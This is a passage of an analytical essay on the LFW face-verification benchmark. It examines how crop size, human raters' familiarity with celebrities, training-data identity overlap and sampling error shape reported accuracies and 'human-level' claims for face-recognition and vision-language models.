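| AdaFace, trained on WebFace12M | 99.09% | 99.27% | 77.31% |
| OpenCLIP | 64.97% | 76.83% | 81.73% |
| CLIP | 63.49% | 68.97% | 70.68% |
| LLaVA | 63.48% | 68.97% | 70.68% |
| BLIP2 | 78.85% | 82.04% | 41.92% |

Sony and colleagues computed these scores on every possible pair, 242,257 genuine and about 87.3 million impostor, rather than on the usual 6,000. George W. Bush's pictures supply 58% of the genuine pairs, a larger share than in the usual test, so the true match rates depend heavily on how alike his pictures are. The comparison between crops is still useful because each model was tested on the same pairs for every crop.

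The face-specific models do not need the background. They accept about 99% of genuine pairs from a tight crop and perform much worse on the full picture. Part of this drop may be due to the size of the face rather than the background. ArcFace takes pictures 112 pixels wide, and if the researchers shrank the full picture to that size, the face would be only about 51 pixels wide, much smaller than the faces ArcFace was trained on. The training pictures also have a large effect on how well a network handles a loose crop. Two versions of AdaFace that differ only in their training pictures accept 77% and 56% of genuine pairs from the full picture.

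A slightly looser crop helps these models. ArcFace's rejections of genuine pairs fell by about a quarter, from 1.14% to 0.86%. Some of that improvement may come from visible details of the event, but a looser crop also shows more of the head. *Exploring Factors for Improving Low Resolution Face Recognition* (2019) reports a similar benefit from a crop 1.3 times the basic size for eight face networks on two other collections, with the largest gains on the least detailed pictures.

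*Preventing Shortcuts in Adapter Training via Providing the Shortcuts* (2025) reports that FaceNet and ArcFace fail to register changes in hairstyle, hair colour, headwear and head shape, and tentatively attributes this to tight training crops. The paper treats this as a defect because it needed a measure of whether two pictures preserve a person's whole appearance, but it is mostly an advantage at a border gate, since travellers change their hair and take off their hats. The evidence is a handful of example pictures rather than a measured rate, but it agrees with the crop experiment. Background scenery can explain very little of a 99.8% LFW score if the system is face-specific and receives a tight crop.

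Results for vision-language models are less uniform. OpenCLIP gained nearly 17 points between the tightest crop and the full picture, but about 12 of those came with the first enlargement, which probably adds more hair and ears than scenery. CLIP gained about 7 points. LLaVA's figures are almost identical to CLIP's because it uses CLIP's image encoder, so they are not separate evidence. BLIP2 improved with the looser crop, then lost about half its matches on the full picture. Changing the crop alters the background, the visible hair and the relative size of the face together. To isolate the background, a researcher would have to replace what lies behind each head without changing the head, then score the same model on both versions.

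*NearID* (2026) tested whether image encoders can tell an object from a near-identical one, both with the background present and with it removed along the object's exact outline. Removing the background raised CLIP's success rate by 41.0%, and those of two other general encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, by 43.3% and 33.9%. It had the opposite effect on CLIP's result on LFW. The two results are consistent because an encoder that uses the background does better when the background goes with identity, as it often does in news photographs, and worse when different objects appear in similar surroundings. The researchers also told larger vision-language models to ignore the background, but this did not fully solve the problem.

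Some general-purpose models do fairly well with the face alone. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) gave open image-and-text models LFW's 6,000 pairs, cropped to the face, and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, got 93.28% right (about 403 errors), while many of the others scored close to chance. A face-specific network made about 10 errors on the same crops. Mechanical Turk raters who saw the images with the faces blacked out had made fewer errors than Qwen2-VL-7B.

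Larger commercial models do better on some hard pairs, and their explanations sometimes mention more than the face. Sony and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 LFW pairs, half of which AdaFace had got wrong. When asked neutrally whether the two pictures showed the same person, GPT-4o was right on all 200. For one pair that AdaFace had wrongly rejected, it mentioned the position of an earring as well as the eyes and the smile. This is weak evidence about GPT-4o's method, because a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. But photographs from the same evening tend to share details like an earring, which a passport photograph taken years earlier probably would not show.

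## Studies of human viewers: famous faces and the human-level claim

In the Mechanical Turk tests that Kumar and colleagues ran in 2009, ten people rated each LFW pair. When they were shown only the face, their combined answers were right for 97.53% of the pairs. For several years researchers treated that figure as human performance and measured their systems against it.

### How 97.53% became the target

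*DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reported a score of 97.35% for Facebook's system of the same name and described the system as "closely approaching human-level performance". The last row of the paper's main results table, labelled "Human, cropped", gives 97.53%. An earlier version of the paper, with a score of 97.25%, had already placed the system "at the brink of human level accuracy".

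The difference of 0.18 percentage points is about 11 pairs in 6,000. DeepFace's score had a standard error (a measure of how much it might vary by chance) of 0.25 points, so the test could not reliably show whether the system or the raters were more accurate.

Taigman's team had good reason to use the face-only figure of 97.53%, since DeepFace also worked from a crop of the face. But raters who saw the whole picture had scored 99.20%. In December 2015 Kemelmacher-Shlizerman counted 11 methods with LFW scores above 99% and called them better than the human rate. All 11 beat the face-only figure, but a method at 99.1% would fall short of the whole-picture figure. FaceNet, at 99.63%, beat both.

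### What the raters already knew

LFW consists of people who were in the news in the early 2000s, so many of the human raters must have seen some of them on television and in newspapers. Kumar and colleagues correctly pointed out that, in the experiment, "unlike the algorithms, humans were not shown any training data". But LFW's curators, Learned-Miller and colleagues, write in their survey that people had an "unfair advantage" because they had seen earlier images of many test subjects, which none of the protocols allows a machine to do. The curators add that researchers still widely cited the human results as a target.

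DeepFace had no such help, as far as its developers could tell. They compared the names in their training data with those in LFW and found no overlap. (Many later models have met the same celebrities in training, which is a separate problem.)

A rater who recognises George W. Bush in both pictures of a genuine pair doesn't need to compare the faces. In an impostor pair, recognising one of the two people is usually enough, because the rater can see that the other picture shows somebody else. Recognition probably helps more with genuine pairs, because the most photographed people, who tend to be famous, supply more of them.

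Recognising the celebrities in the photos raises the human raters' score but does not affect DeepFace's, which was about 159 pairs wrong. Correcting for familiarity would therefore lower the human baseline and make DeepFace look better by comparison. If recognition helped the raters get as few as 11 more pairs right, DeepFace had already matched a group of ten people who did not know the faces.

### The same photographs, with and without familiarity

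Psychologists have measured how much it helps to know a face. In *Variability in photos of the same face*, Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) printed 40 photographs on cards, 20 each of two Dutch celebrities. They used the first Google Images results that were large enough, roughly frontal and unobstructed, so the pictures had much in common with LFW's. They asked 20 British students who did not know the two women to sort the cards into one pile per person, without telling them how many people the photographs showed.

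The students made a median of 7.5 piles, with a range of 3 to 16, and none made the correct two. When 20 Dutch volunteers who knew the women sorted the same cards, almost all did it perfectly, and none made more than five piles.

These piles can be converted into the error rates used for verification. Suppose a student makes four piles for each woman and never puts both women in the same pile. Each woman's 20 photographs form 190 genuine pairs. With five photographs in each pile, the student puts only 40 of those pairs together and rejects the other 79%. With the most uneven split, 17 photographs in one pile and one in each of the other three, the student still rejects 28%.

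On average, the students made fewer than one mistake each in which they put the two women in the same pile. Nearly all their errors were false non-matches. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that viewers who don't know a face can't tell changes in the image from differences between faces, and that familiarity solves this problem. The experiment used only two faces, and the two groups of viewers came from different countries. But both groups sorted the same cards, so poor picture quality can't explain the students' results.

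Familiarity is also a matter of degree. In another experiment, Jenkins and colleagues showed 20 students 12 photographs each of 40 British celebrities and asked them to rate how good a likeness each one was. Celebrities known to more of the students got higher ratings from those who knew the face (a correlation of 0.95). An LFW rater who had barely noticed a politician on the news may therefore have had some of the advantage that the Dutch volunteers had.

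People make mistakes when matching unfamiliar faces, even in very good photographs. The Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard psychological test, consists of 168 pairs, half of them genuine. The faces are well lit and look straight at the camera, and the two pictures in a genuine pair come from different cameras. According to *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a paper on how well people recognise low-resolution faces, 300 untrained people got 89.9% right on average (92% of the genuine pairs and 88% of the impostor pairs). The test's designers chose impostor pairs that look alike to people, which makes them harder than LFW's randomly drawn ones. The genuine pairs should be easier than most of LFW's because both pictures were taken minutes apart in one session.

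### Passport officers

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested staff at the Sydney Passport Office, who compared faces for a living and had on average more than eight years' experience. Thirty officers sat at their desks while students came up one at a time with a numbered card. The officer typed in the number, saw a photograph for ten seconds and decided whether it showed the student.

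The officers wrongly accepted 14% of the false photographs and wrongly rejected 6% of the valid ones. The valid photographs were only a few days old. Each false one showed the most similar-looking fellow student from a group of only 17 of the same sex. A real fraudster can search much more widely for a lookalike. Officers with longer service did no better.

Two years later, White and colleagues collected new pictures of 21 of the students. They asked 27 officers and 38 untrained students to compare these with the two-year-old photographs and with the subjects' driving licences or passports. Across both groups, viewers got 70.9% of the genuine pairs and 89.4% of the impostor pairs right. The officers took much longer to decide but were not significantly more accurate overall, though the untrained students did particularly badly on genuine pairs with official documents. On a 40-pair version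 of the Glasgow test, 30 officers averaged 79.2%, against a norm of 81.3% for the general population. Some officers made no mistakes on these tests, while others scored below 70%.

LFW's raters rejected at most 4.9% of genuine pairs, compared with 29.1% in Sydney. That upper limit assumes that all of their roughly 148 errors on face-only images fell on genuine pairs. The passage of time doesn't obviously explain the difference, because LFW's pictures of one person can also be up to about two years apart. Familiarity with the faces is one likely reason. Some of LFW's genuine pairs also come from a single event, and because its impostors look clearly different, a viewer can be less strict about calling a match. The figures also differ because Kumar's team averaged ten people's answers.

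### Forensic examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, compared people with four algorithms on faces chosen to be unfamiliar to both. They selected pairs that both people and earlier algorithms had found very hard, and checked that none of the four algorithms had trained on images from the same collection. People rated each pair from −3 (surely different people) to +3 (surely the same person).

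Phillips and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC) of true match rate against false match rate. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen genuine pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen impostor pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They also averaged the ratings of up to ten people from the same group.

| Who judged the pairs | Number tested | Median AUC, one person or algorithm | Median AUC, averaged ratings |
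|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic face examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 1.00 (four people) |
| Forensic face reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 0.98 (ten people) |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 1.00 (three people) |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 0.97 (ten people) |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 0.88 (ten people) |
| Algorithm from 2015 | | 0.68 | |
| Algorithm from 2016 | | 0.76 | |
| Weaker algorithm from 2017 | | 0.85 | |
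| Stronger algorithm from 2017 | | 0.96 | |

Examiners make slow, detailed comparisons that can serve as evidence in court, while reviewers make quicker ones to produce leads. Super-recognisers are people with no forensic training who are unusually good with faces. These three groups and the fingerprint examiners had three months to finish the test, but the students had a single session, so haste may explain some of the students' deficit. The time limit doesn't explain why the fingerprint examiners, who had no training in faces, also did worse than all three groups of face specialists.

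The publicly available 2015 algorithm did no better than the median student. That year, Kemelmacher-Shlizerman counted 11 methods above 99% on LFW. The best 2017 algorithm beat 73% of the face specialists, although 35% of the examiners still did better. When Phillips and colleagues averaged its scores with one examiner's, the median AUC reached 1.00, better than two examiners working together.

People vary so much in how well they match faces that "human-level" has no single meaning. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, students averaged 82% on another hard matching test, forensic examiners 90% and seven super-recognisers 97%. A system that scored 90% would be better than the average student but well below the average super-recogniser.

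### Ten raters for every answer

The results for averaged ratings suggest that the human score on LFW may be high because ten people rated each pair, and that the fame of the faces may have had little to do with it.

Averaging raised the students' AUC from 0.68 to 0.88, which reduced the shortfall from a perfect score by about 62%. If it reduced LFW errors by the same proportion, a single rater seeing only the face would have got about 6.6% of pairs wrong, or 395 in 6,000, instead of 148. Applying the same reduction to strangers' results elsewhere gives about 96% for ten people on the Glasgow test and 93% on White's comparison of photographs. These figures are rough, because AUC is a different measure from accuracy and averaging helps more on some tests than on others, but they suggest that averaging could account for much of the gap between an ordinary stranger's accuracy and 97.53%. LFW's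 easy impostor pairs could account for some of the rest, so fame may contribute only a percentage point or two.

Averaging strangers' answers can't help when a pair misleads almost all of them, but averaging in a few raters who know the face can correct the mistake. If three of ten raters recognise the person and answer +3, while seven strangers lean towards "different" and answer −1, the total is 9 − 7 = 2. The average is positive, so the group gets the pair right although most of its members were wrong. Kumar's raters gave their confidence in each answer, so a minority could have swayed the result in this way.

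Kumar and colleagues did not report which people their raters recognised, so nobody can calculate the effect of fame from their data. Miller, Brossard and colleagues (2015) ran the closest test, using different photographs, in *MegaFace*, an earlier paper from the MegaFace project. They ranked 530 celebrities by the number of Google image results for each name, then asked Mechanical Turk workers to match photographs of the 50 most popular and the 50 least popular among thousands of pictures of ordinary people.

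At a false match rate of one in 500, workers accepted 43.6% of the genuine pairs for the more popular celebrities and 39.4% for the less popular. At one in 20, they accepted 78.2% and 74.7%. The difference is small, but the number of search results is a crude measure of whether a particular worker knows a face. Both groups were also celebrities, so the comparison probably understates the effect of complete unfamiliarity. The human-level claim on LFW rested on a small difference too. DeepFace scored 0.18 points below the human score, and because half of LFW's pairs are genuine, raising the true match rate by 0.36 points would add that much accuracy.

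### What "better than humans on LFW" means

Taken literally, the human-level claim means that a system got more of the 6,000 pairs right than groups of ten online raters did in 2009. The raters benefited from having their answers averaged and from the fame of the people pictured, so we can safely infer that such a system beats a typical person who doesn't know the faces on pairs like these. The public ArcFace model made about 11 errors, far fewer than the 48 that raters made even when they saw the whole picture, though it may also have benefited if its training data included LFW's celebrities.

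A "human-level" score on LFW does not mean that a system can recognise a face as well as someone who knows the person. The Dutch volunteers had no trouble with photographs that British students took to show many different people, and LFW's human figure combines viewers who knew the faces with viewers who did not, in unknown proportions. Kumar's team did not set out to recruit forensic examiners or super-recognisers, so the figure does not represent them either.

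Outperforming people who do not know the traveller is also a low standard for a border gate. The Sydney officers accepted one false photograph in seven. A machine that accepted one in 100 would do much better, but its false match rate would still be 10,000 times the one-in-a-million rate at which NIST reports border comparisons.

By 2015, machines were clearly better than online workers at searching through many faces. Miller and colleagues found that groups of workers put the right person first among 10,000 others only 23.9% of the time, while FaceNet did so among a million 75% of the time. But a passport office that searches for duplicate applications may still ask a person to check the software's list of candidates. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, which used real passport photographs, untrained people got more than half of these lists wrong. Passport officers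 who checked an average of 60 lists a day did no better. Both groups had to choose among lookalikes, because the software had filled each list with faces that resembled the applicant's. LFW pairs its impostors at random, so they rarely look alike.

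## Audits of training data: test celebrities the models have already seen

A network, like a human rater, may have seen LFW's celebrities before. LFW's rules forbid training on pictures of people in the test set, but most face-specific models learn from photographs that their makers found by searching the web for celebrities' names, and many of those celebrities are in LFW.

### How the overlap arises

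Photographing 100,000 people dozens of times each is impractical, so developers collect images from the web. MS-Celeb-1M, one of the most widely used training sets, contains about 10 million web images of 100,000 people, chosen from a list of celebrity names. Other groups cleaned it and released the results as MS1MV2 and MS1MV3. Glint360K, with 360,000 people, builds on MS1MV2, and WebFace42M, with about two million, takes part of its name list from MS-Celeb-1M. Many of the people in LFW's news photographs are probably on such lists.

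A test set's overlap with training data depends heavily on how the test set was collected. Dai and colleagues searched WebFace42M for the people in five test sets of masked faces. Two of the test sets came from lists of Chinese celebrities, and 60.0% and 49.3% of their people appeared to be in WebFace42M. The makers of the other three had photographed people themselves, and at most 0.3% of the people in each set appeared to be in WebFace42M.

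Most current networks learn by sorting. The network receives a photograph and has to assign it to the right person out of all those in the training set. Each person has a direction in the space of embeddings, and the network scores the photograph by the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between its embedding and that direction. ArcFace makes the task harder by replacing the right person's score, $\cos\theta$, with

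$$\cos(\theta + 0.5),$$

which adds a handicap of about 29 degrees. To overcome it, the network must bring each person's photographs close together and move them well away from everyone else's. Developers then discard the list of people and keep only the part of the network that produces embeddings. That part has had long practice at separating these particular faces, which can help it with new photographs of them.

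Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*, trained 180 networks on different numbers of people from WebFace4M, a smaller version of WebFace42M. They compared the embeddings of people each network had trained on with those of other people from the same collection. The best of four measures of how tightly a person's embeddings cluster separated the two groups almost perfectly when a network had trained on only 1,000 people. With 100,000 people, a randomly chosen person from the training set scored higher than a randomly chosen person outside it only 64% to 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A network that has to separate more people probably relies more on features that work for any face, but the faces it trained on still have some advantage.

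### Nearly half the people in LFW's test

Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, searched MS1MV2 for the people in LFW. For each of the 12,000 images in LFW's 6,000 test pairs, counting repeats, they used an ArcFace network to find the two most similar images in MS1MV2. Human annotators then marked whether each of the 24,000 resulting pairs showed the same person, and whether the two images were copies of the same photograph.

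They found 2,009 of LFW's 5,749 people (35%) in MS1MV2, along with copies or near-copies of 384 LFW images. The paper gives the first figure as 46.93% of the identities in LFW, but that percentage covers only the people who appear in the test pairs, whom *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) counts as 4,281. The share of genuine pairs affected is probably higher, because famous people supply more of these pairs than others do.

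The matching network used in the search had trained on Glint360K, which builds on MS1MV2, so it was not an independent check of who was in MS1MV2. The human annotators should have caught most of its false matches, but they made mistakes too. Wu and colleagues re-examined pairs that the network had rated very similar but the annotators had marked as different people, and they believed some of these pairs showed the same person.

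The public ArcFace model that scores 99.82% on LFW was trained on Glint360K, so its training data very probably included photographs of nearly half the people in the test. LFW's rules forbid this overlap.

### What happens when the people are removed

*Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2020) was the first study of how much it helps a system to have the people it is tested on in its training data. When searching a gallery of stored faces, the system ranked the right person first 79.71% of the time for people whose names were in its training data, and 75.73% of the time for others. The two groups contained different people, so one group may have had easier photographs.

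Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the training data and keeping the test the same. The 2,009 people they had found were spread over 2,195 folders in MS1MV2, because some people appear under more than one identity. Arnold Schwarzenegger, for example, has at least three folders. The group made one version of MS1MV2 without these folders. A second version kept them and dropped 2,195 others at random, so that both versions had the same number of folders. A third was the second with each person's folders merged. They trained networks on each version with six methods, including ArcFace and AdaFace.

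The table compares the version that excludes LFW's people to the merged version that includes them, on LFW and on four harder tests made from LFW's people. Each accuracy is an average over the six methods.

| Test | Main difficulty | LFW's people removed | LFW's people included | Gain (points) | Share of errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | | 99.785% | 99.788% | 0.003 | 2% |
| CALFW | Age differences | 96.05% | 96.12% | 0.07 | 2% |
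| CPLFW | Pose differences | 92.96% | 93.11% | 0.14 | 2% |
| MLFW | Masks added by software | 89.55% | 90.18% | 0.63 | 6% |
| TALFW | Noise designed to fool networks | 63.41% | 64.43% | 1.02 | 3% |

The paper reports gains of 0.04 to 1.01 points, with 0.04 on LFW. Those figures come from rows labelled as averages, but the rows are almost identical to the results of a single method, CosFace. The averages above use the paper's results for all six methods.

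On LFW, the gain is a fifth of a pair out of 6,000. Four methods did slightly better with the overlap and two did slightly worse, including ArcFace, which lost 0.08 points, or about five pairs. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show that the overlap had any effect on LFW scores.

Wu and colleagues conclude that overlap matters more on harder tests, which is true in percentage points, partly because the networks make more errors on those tests and so have more to correct. Without LFW's people in their training data, the networks got only about 13 of LFW's 6,000 pairs wrong, and some of those may be mistakes in LFW's labels. Overlap reduced the number of errors by about 2% on each of LFW, CALFW and CPLFW. The reduction was larger on the two hardest tests, but it did not rise steadily with difficulty.

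Developers usually train on MS1MV2 without merging folders that belong to the same person, and this seems to cancel most of the benefit of having LFW's people in the training data. The split folders probably train the network to push apart photographs of the same person. Average accuracy on LFW, CALFW and CPLFW was 96.26% with the unmerged version and 96.28% when LFW's people were absent. On LFW alone, the unmerged version did better by about two pairs.

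Other evidence also suggests that a network can reach 99.8% on LFW without training on people who appear in it. WebFace42M's makers say they removed people who matched LFW, and Dai and colleagues found no more matches than they would expect from false alarms. Öztürk and Marcel compared identifiers and found no LFW people in WebFace4M. In their *Goldilocks* paper, Wu and colleagues trained five methods separately on MS1MV2 and WebFace4M. The LFW scores averaged 99.80% and 99.79%, a difference of less than one pair.

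They also tested these methods on 6,000 pairs of randomly chosen mugshots, whose subjects are very unlikely to be in training sets of web celebrities. The methods scored between 99.78% and 99.85%. Mugshots are easier than news photographs because people face the camera in even light, but these results suggest that a network can score almost perfectly on an easy test without having trained on the people in it.

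Developers have less reason to dismiss overlap between training and test data when the test is harder. Whether a test score is inflated depends more on the share of the test people that the network has trained on than on their share of the training set. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (2026), which introduces a test of celebrity twins, argues that any overlap is unlikely to matter because those twins would be a tiny share of the training set. But the folders that Wu and colleagues removed were only about 2.6% of those in MS1MV2, and they covered nearly half of the people in LFW's test.

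### Overlap at strict operating points

LFW accuracy reflects a loose threshold. Dai and colleagues studied the effect of overlap at the much stricter thresholds that border gates need. They kept the same network, trained on WebFace42M, and changed which people were in the test. Their test set was MS1MV3, which is normally used for training.

They compared each person in MS1MV3 with one photograph of each person in WebFace42M to find who was in both collections. Even someone absent from WebFace42M will have a fairly close match among its two million faces, so they needed a cut-off that would exclude most of these false matches. To set it, they took 4,000 people from WebFace42M, hid each person's own entry and found the best match among the rest. If nobody was listed twice, all these matches were wrong, and only 0.1% of them scored above 0.52. They therefore counted an MS1MV3 person as present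 in WebFace42M if the best match scored above that.

By this test, 88.6% of the people in MS1MV3 were also in WebFace42M. Dai and colleagues removed them and merged labels that belonged to the same person, which left 10,102 of the original 93,431 identities. The network's false non-match rate (FNMR) rose sharply.

| FMR | FNMR, everyone in MS1MV3 | FNMR, after removing the overlap | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
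| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 times |
| 1 in a million | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 times |

Much of the increase at the strictest setting comes from the threshold. When the FMR is set at one in a million, the threshold depends on the highest-scoring impostor pairs. Training pushes the people in the training set apart, so pairs of them rarely score that high. One impostor pair in a million scored above 0.31 among people the network had trained on, compared with 0.53 among people it had not.

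Including people from the training data in the test therefore lowers the threshold from 0.53 to 0.34. A genuine pair with a similarity of 0.45 passes only at the lower threshold. Most travellers at a border gate would not be in the training data, so an operator who used the 0.34 threshold there would get a false match rate far above one in a million.

The rest of the increase comes from the genuine pairs, which scored lower for people outside the training data. Dai and colleagues separated the two effects by testing those people's genuine pairs at the old threshold. The FNMR rose from 1.38% to 4.72%, a factor of 3.4. Moving to the new threshold raised it to 19.14%, a further factor of 4.1. At an FMR of one in 10,000, the two thresholds were almost the same (0.195 and 0.205), so nearly all of the increase came from the genuine pairs.

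These factors do not apply to LFW scores. Dai and colleagues measured them on MS1MV3, and the threshold effect should be negligible at the FMR that LFW's procedure tends to produce (roughly 0.3% for FaceNet). Even at an FMR of 0.1%, the impostor pairs gave almost the same threshold whether or not the network had trained on the people in them (0.149 and 0.150). This helps explain how overlap can have a large effect at a strict operating point but almost none on LFW accuracy.

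### How far the audit can be trusted

As a control, Dai and colleagues drew 20 random groups of people from MS1MV3, each the same size as the group left after the removal. At an FMR of one in a million, the FNMR for these groups ranged from 1.24% to 1.87%, close to the original 1.38%. The smaller number of people therefore does not explain the jump to 19.14%.

This control cannot rule out that the remaining people were harder to recognise, although the paper takes it to do so. A random group is about as difficult as the whole collection, but the people left after the removal were not chosen at random. Someone with blurred or mislabelled photographs is less likely to match their own entry in WebFace42M, so the audit tends to leave such people in the test, where their genuine pairs are also more likely to fail. Merging people listed under two labels does not fix folders that mix photographs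 of different people.

Results from a second network give some reason to suspect this. It had trained on only 600,000 of the WebFace people, so probably on fewer of those the audit removed. Yet at an FMR of one in 10,000, its FNMR rose 3.7-fold, about as much as the first network's. At one in a million, it rose 6.6-fold, much less than the first network's 13.9-fold. The smaller rise at the strict setting fits an effect of training, but the similar rise at the looser one could mean that the remaining people were harder to match. Testing a network that had trained on neither collection would help to settle this.

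Dai and colleagues checked their method by eye on IJB-C, a different test set of photographs and video frames. The audit had flagged 510 of IJB-C's 3,567 subjects, or 14.3%, as present in WebFace42M, whose makers had said they removed overlap with IJB-C. One annotator looked at 100 of the flagged matches. In 42 cases the training image was too poor to judge, for instance blank or badly blurred. The annotator confirmed 40 of the other 58. After weighting for how the sample was drawn, the confirmation rate was 69.2%, which puts the real overlap at about 9.9% of subjects. If all the unjudgeable matches were wrong, the confirmation rate would fall to 50.7%.

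Nobody made the same check on the people removed from MS1MV3, where the increases in FNMR were measured. The largest increase, 13.9 times, is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5 to 17.2 times. Other researchers will find it hard to repeat the work because WebFace42M's official site has closed. The direction of the effect is well supported, but a buyer could not use 13.9 as a correction factor for another system's results.

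Overlap can also distort comparisons between systems. At an FMR of one in a million on the full MS1MV3 set, the second network rejected 3.2 times as many genuine pairs as the first. With the overlap removed, it rejected 1.5 times as many.

### Vision-language models: comparing faces or naming them

Researchers could search MS1MV2 and WebFace42M because they had copies. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's training data, so outsiders can't check whether it includes people in LFW. LFW's photographs have been on the web with the people's names since 2007, and many of those people appear in numerous other captioned pictures.

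GPT-4o's perfect result on 200 LFW pairs is therefore hard to interpret. Sony and colleagues chose 50 pairs that AdaFace had wrongly matched, 50 it had wrongly rejected and 100 it had judged correctly. AdaFace makes fewer than 100 errors on the standard 6,000 pairs, so these pairs were specially selected. Some of the errors were also easy to spot. In a few cases AdaFace had received a crop of the wrong person, and one false match paired a man in a cap with a long-haired woman.

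The result also depended on the prompt. Sony and colleagues asked GPT-4o the neutral question, but in other versions they gave it AdaFace's similarity score, with or without AdaFace's verdict, and asked it to explain the result.

| What GPT-4o was told | Right where AdaFace was wrong | Right where AdaFace was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about another system | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 200 of 200 |
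| The similarity score | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 150 of 200 |
| The score and AdaFace's verdict | 16 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 116 of 200 |

When AdaFace wrongly matched two people, GPT-4o often described differences between their faces but still classified them as the same person. A prompt that asks such a model to check another system's decisions should leave those decisions out.

Sony and colleagues scrambled the file names, which in LFW contain the person's name, but did not test whether GPT-4o recognised the faces. If it recognised them, it could, like a human rater, have answered without comparing them.

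Some general models recognise many famous faces. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026), CLIP, which matches images with text, picked the right name for a face from a list of 500 celebrities up to 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. Other models recognise far fewer. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), Shahgir, Chen and colleagues showed InternVL3.5-14B pictures of 21 very famous people, and it consistently named only Barack Obama and Donald Trump.

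Shahgir and colleagues also measured how much being able to name a face helps a model match it. They asked each model to name a set of East Asian male celebrities and kept those it recognised, between 8 and 11 per model. For comparison, they used computer-generated faces of invented East Asian men. To keep the style consistent, they had one image generator produce four new pictures of every person, real or invented. The model then saw one face and had to pick the same person from four other pictures, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

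| Model | Celebrities it could name | Invented people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 84.2% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.9% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.8% | 32.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50.4% | 36.5% |

Every model did much better with people it could name. Shahgir and colleagues also translated the internal signals of Gemma 3 12B into words, layer by layer. When the model processed a picture of the singer Jungkook, his name appeared in the later layers, followed by the name of his band, BTS, even though the model had not been asked who he was.

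The celebrities may also have looked more distinct from one another than the invented men, which would make them easier to match with or without a name. An experiment with meaningless squiggles avoids this problem. Qwen3-VL-2B matched only 29.0% of them correctly at first. After the researchers taught it to name each squiggle after an ordinary object, such as "brick" or "anchor", it matched 86.0% of the same squiggles. Names can therefore help a model match things it could not match before.

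Models can also learn to compare directly. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-VL-2B only on matching squiggles, it got 98.7% right on new ones it had no names for, and its accuracy on the invented faces rose from 41.1% to 60.4%.

GPT-4o was not part of this study. Sony and colleagues gave it harder pictures from IJB-S, a surveillance benchmark with only 202 people. On 4,000 pairs chosen because AdaFace found them difficult, GPT-4o got 74.45% right, counting 221 refusals as errors. The people in IJB-S are probably much less famous than those in LFW, but many of the pictures are also worse, so the drop from 100% does not show that GPT-4o had relied on recognising celebrities. A better test would be to ask GPT-4o to name everyone in a set of LFW pairs, then compare its accuracy on the people it could name with its accuracy on those it couldn't.

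## What 6,000 pairs can and cannot measure

Leading systems often differ by only a few of LFW's 6,000 pairs, and a test that small can't distinguish such differences from luck. When Wu and colleagues removed LFW's people from the training data, the average score changed by even less, a fifth of a pair. The test is also far too small to measure the low false match rates that border systems need.

### How much of a score is luck

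Each pair counts for 1/6,000 of the score, or 0.017 percentage points, so a system that scores 99.80% has made 12 errors. The same system might have made 9 errors, or 16, on a different 6,000 pairs drawn from the same kind of photographs. A buyer would like to know its average score over many such draws.

Rare, independent errors follow a Poisson distribution. If a system averages $\lambda$ errors per 6,000 pairs, the chance that it makes exactly $k$ in one test is

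$$\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}.$$

If a system makes 12 errors on the 6,000 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its average number of errors runs from about 6 to 21, which is a true accuracy between 99.65% and 99.90%. The interval has these limits because a system that averages 6.2 errors has about a 2.5% chance of making 12 or more, and one that averages 21 has about the same chance of making 12 or fewer.

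Comparing two systems on the same pairs is more precise, because only the pairs on which they disagree matter. If the systems are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. The probability that six disagreements all favour the same system is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, and for five it is about 6%. The smallest difference that can be significant at the usual 5% level is therefore six pairs, or 0.1 percentage points, and only if the better system also gets right every pair the other did. Scores of 99.80% and 99.85% are three pairs apart, too few to show which system is better, however the answers are analysed.

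Even a twofold difference in errors can be due to chance. FaceNet made about 22 errors and the public ArcFace model about 11. If they never failed on the same pair, they disagreed on 33 pairs and ArcFace was right on 22 of them. Two equally accurate models would split at least that unevenly 8% of the time. If they had five errors in common, the split is 17 to 6 and the probability falls to 3.5%. A reader can't tell from the two scores how many errors the models shared.

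In LFW's rules, Learned-Miller and colleagues tell researchers to report this uncertainty as the standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation of the ten subset accuracies divided by $\sqrt{10}$. The table compares the standard errors of some leading systems of 2014 and 2015, as listed in the curators' survey, with the standard error expected from 6,000 independent pairs.

| System | LFW accuracy | Wrong pairs (approx.) | Published standard error | Expected standard error |
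|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepID2 | 99.15% | 51 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
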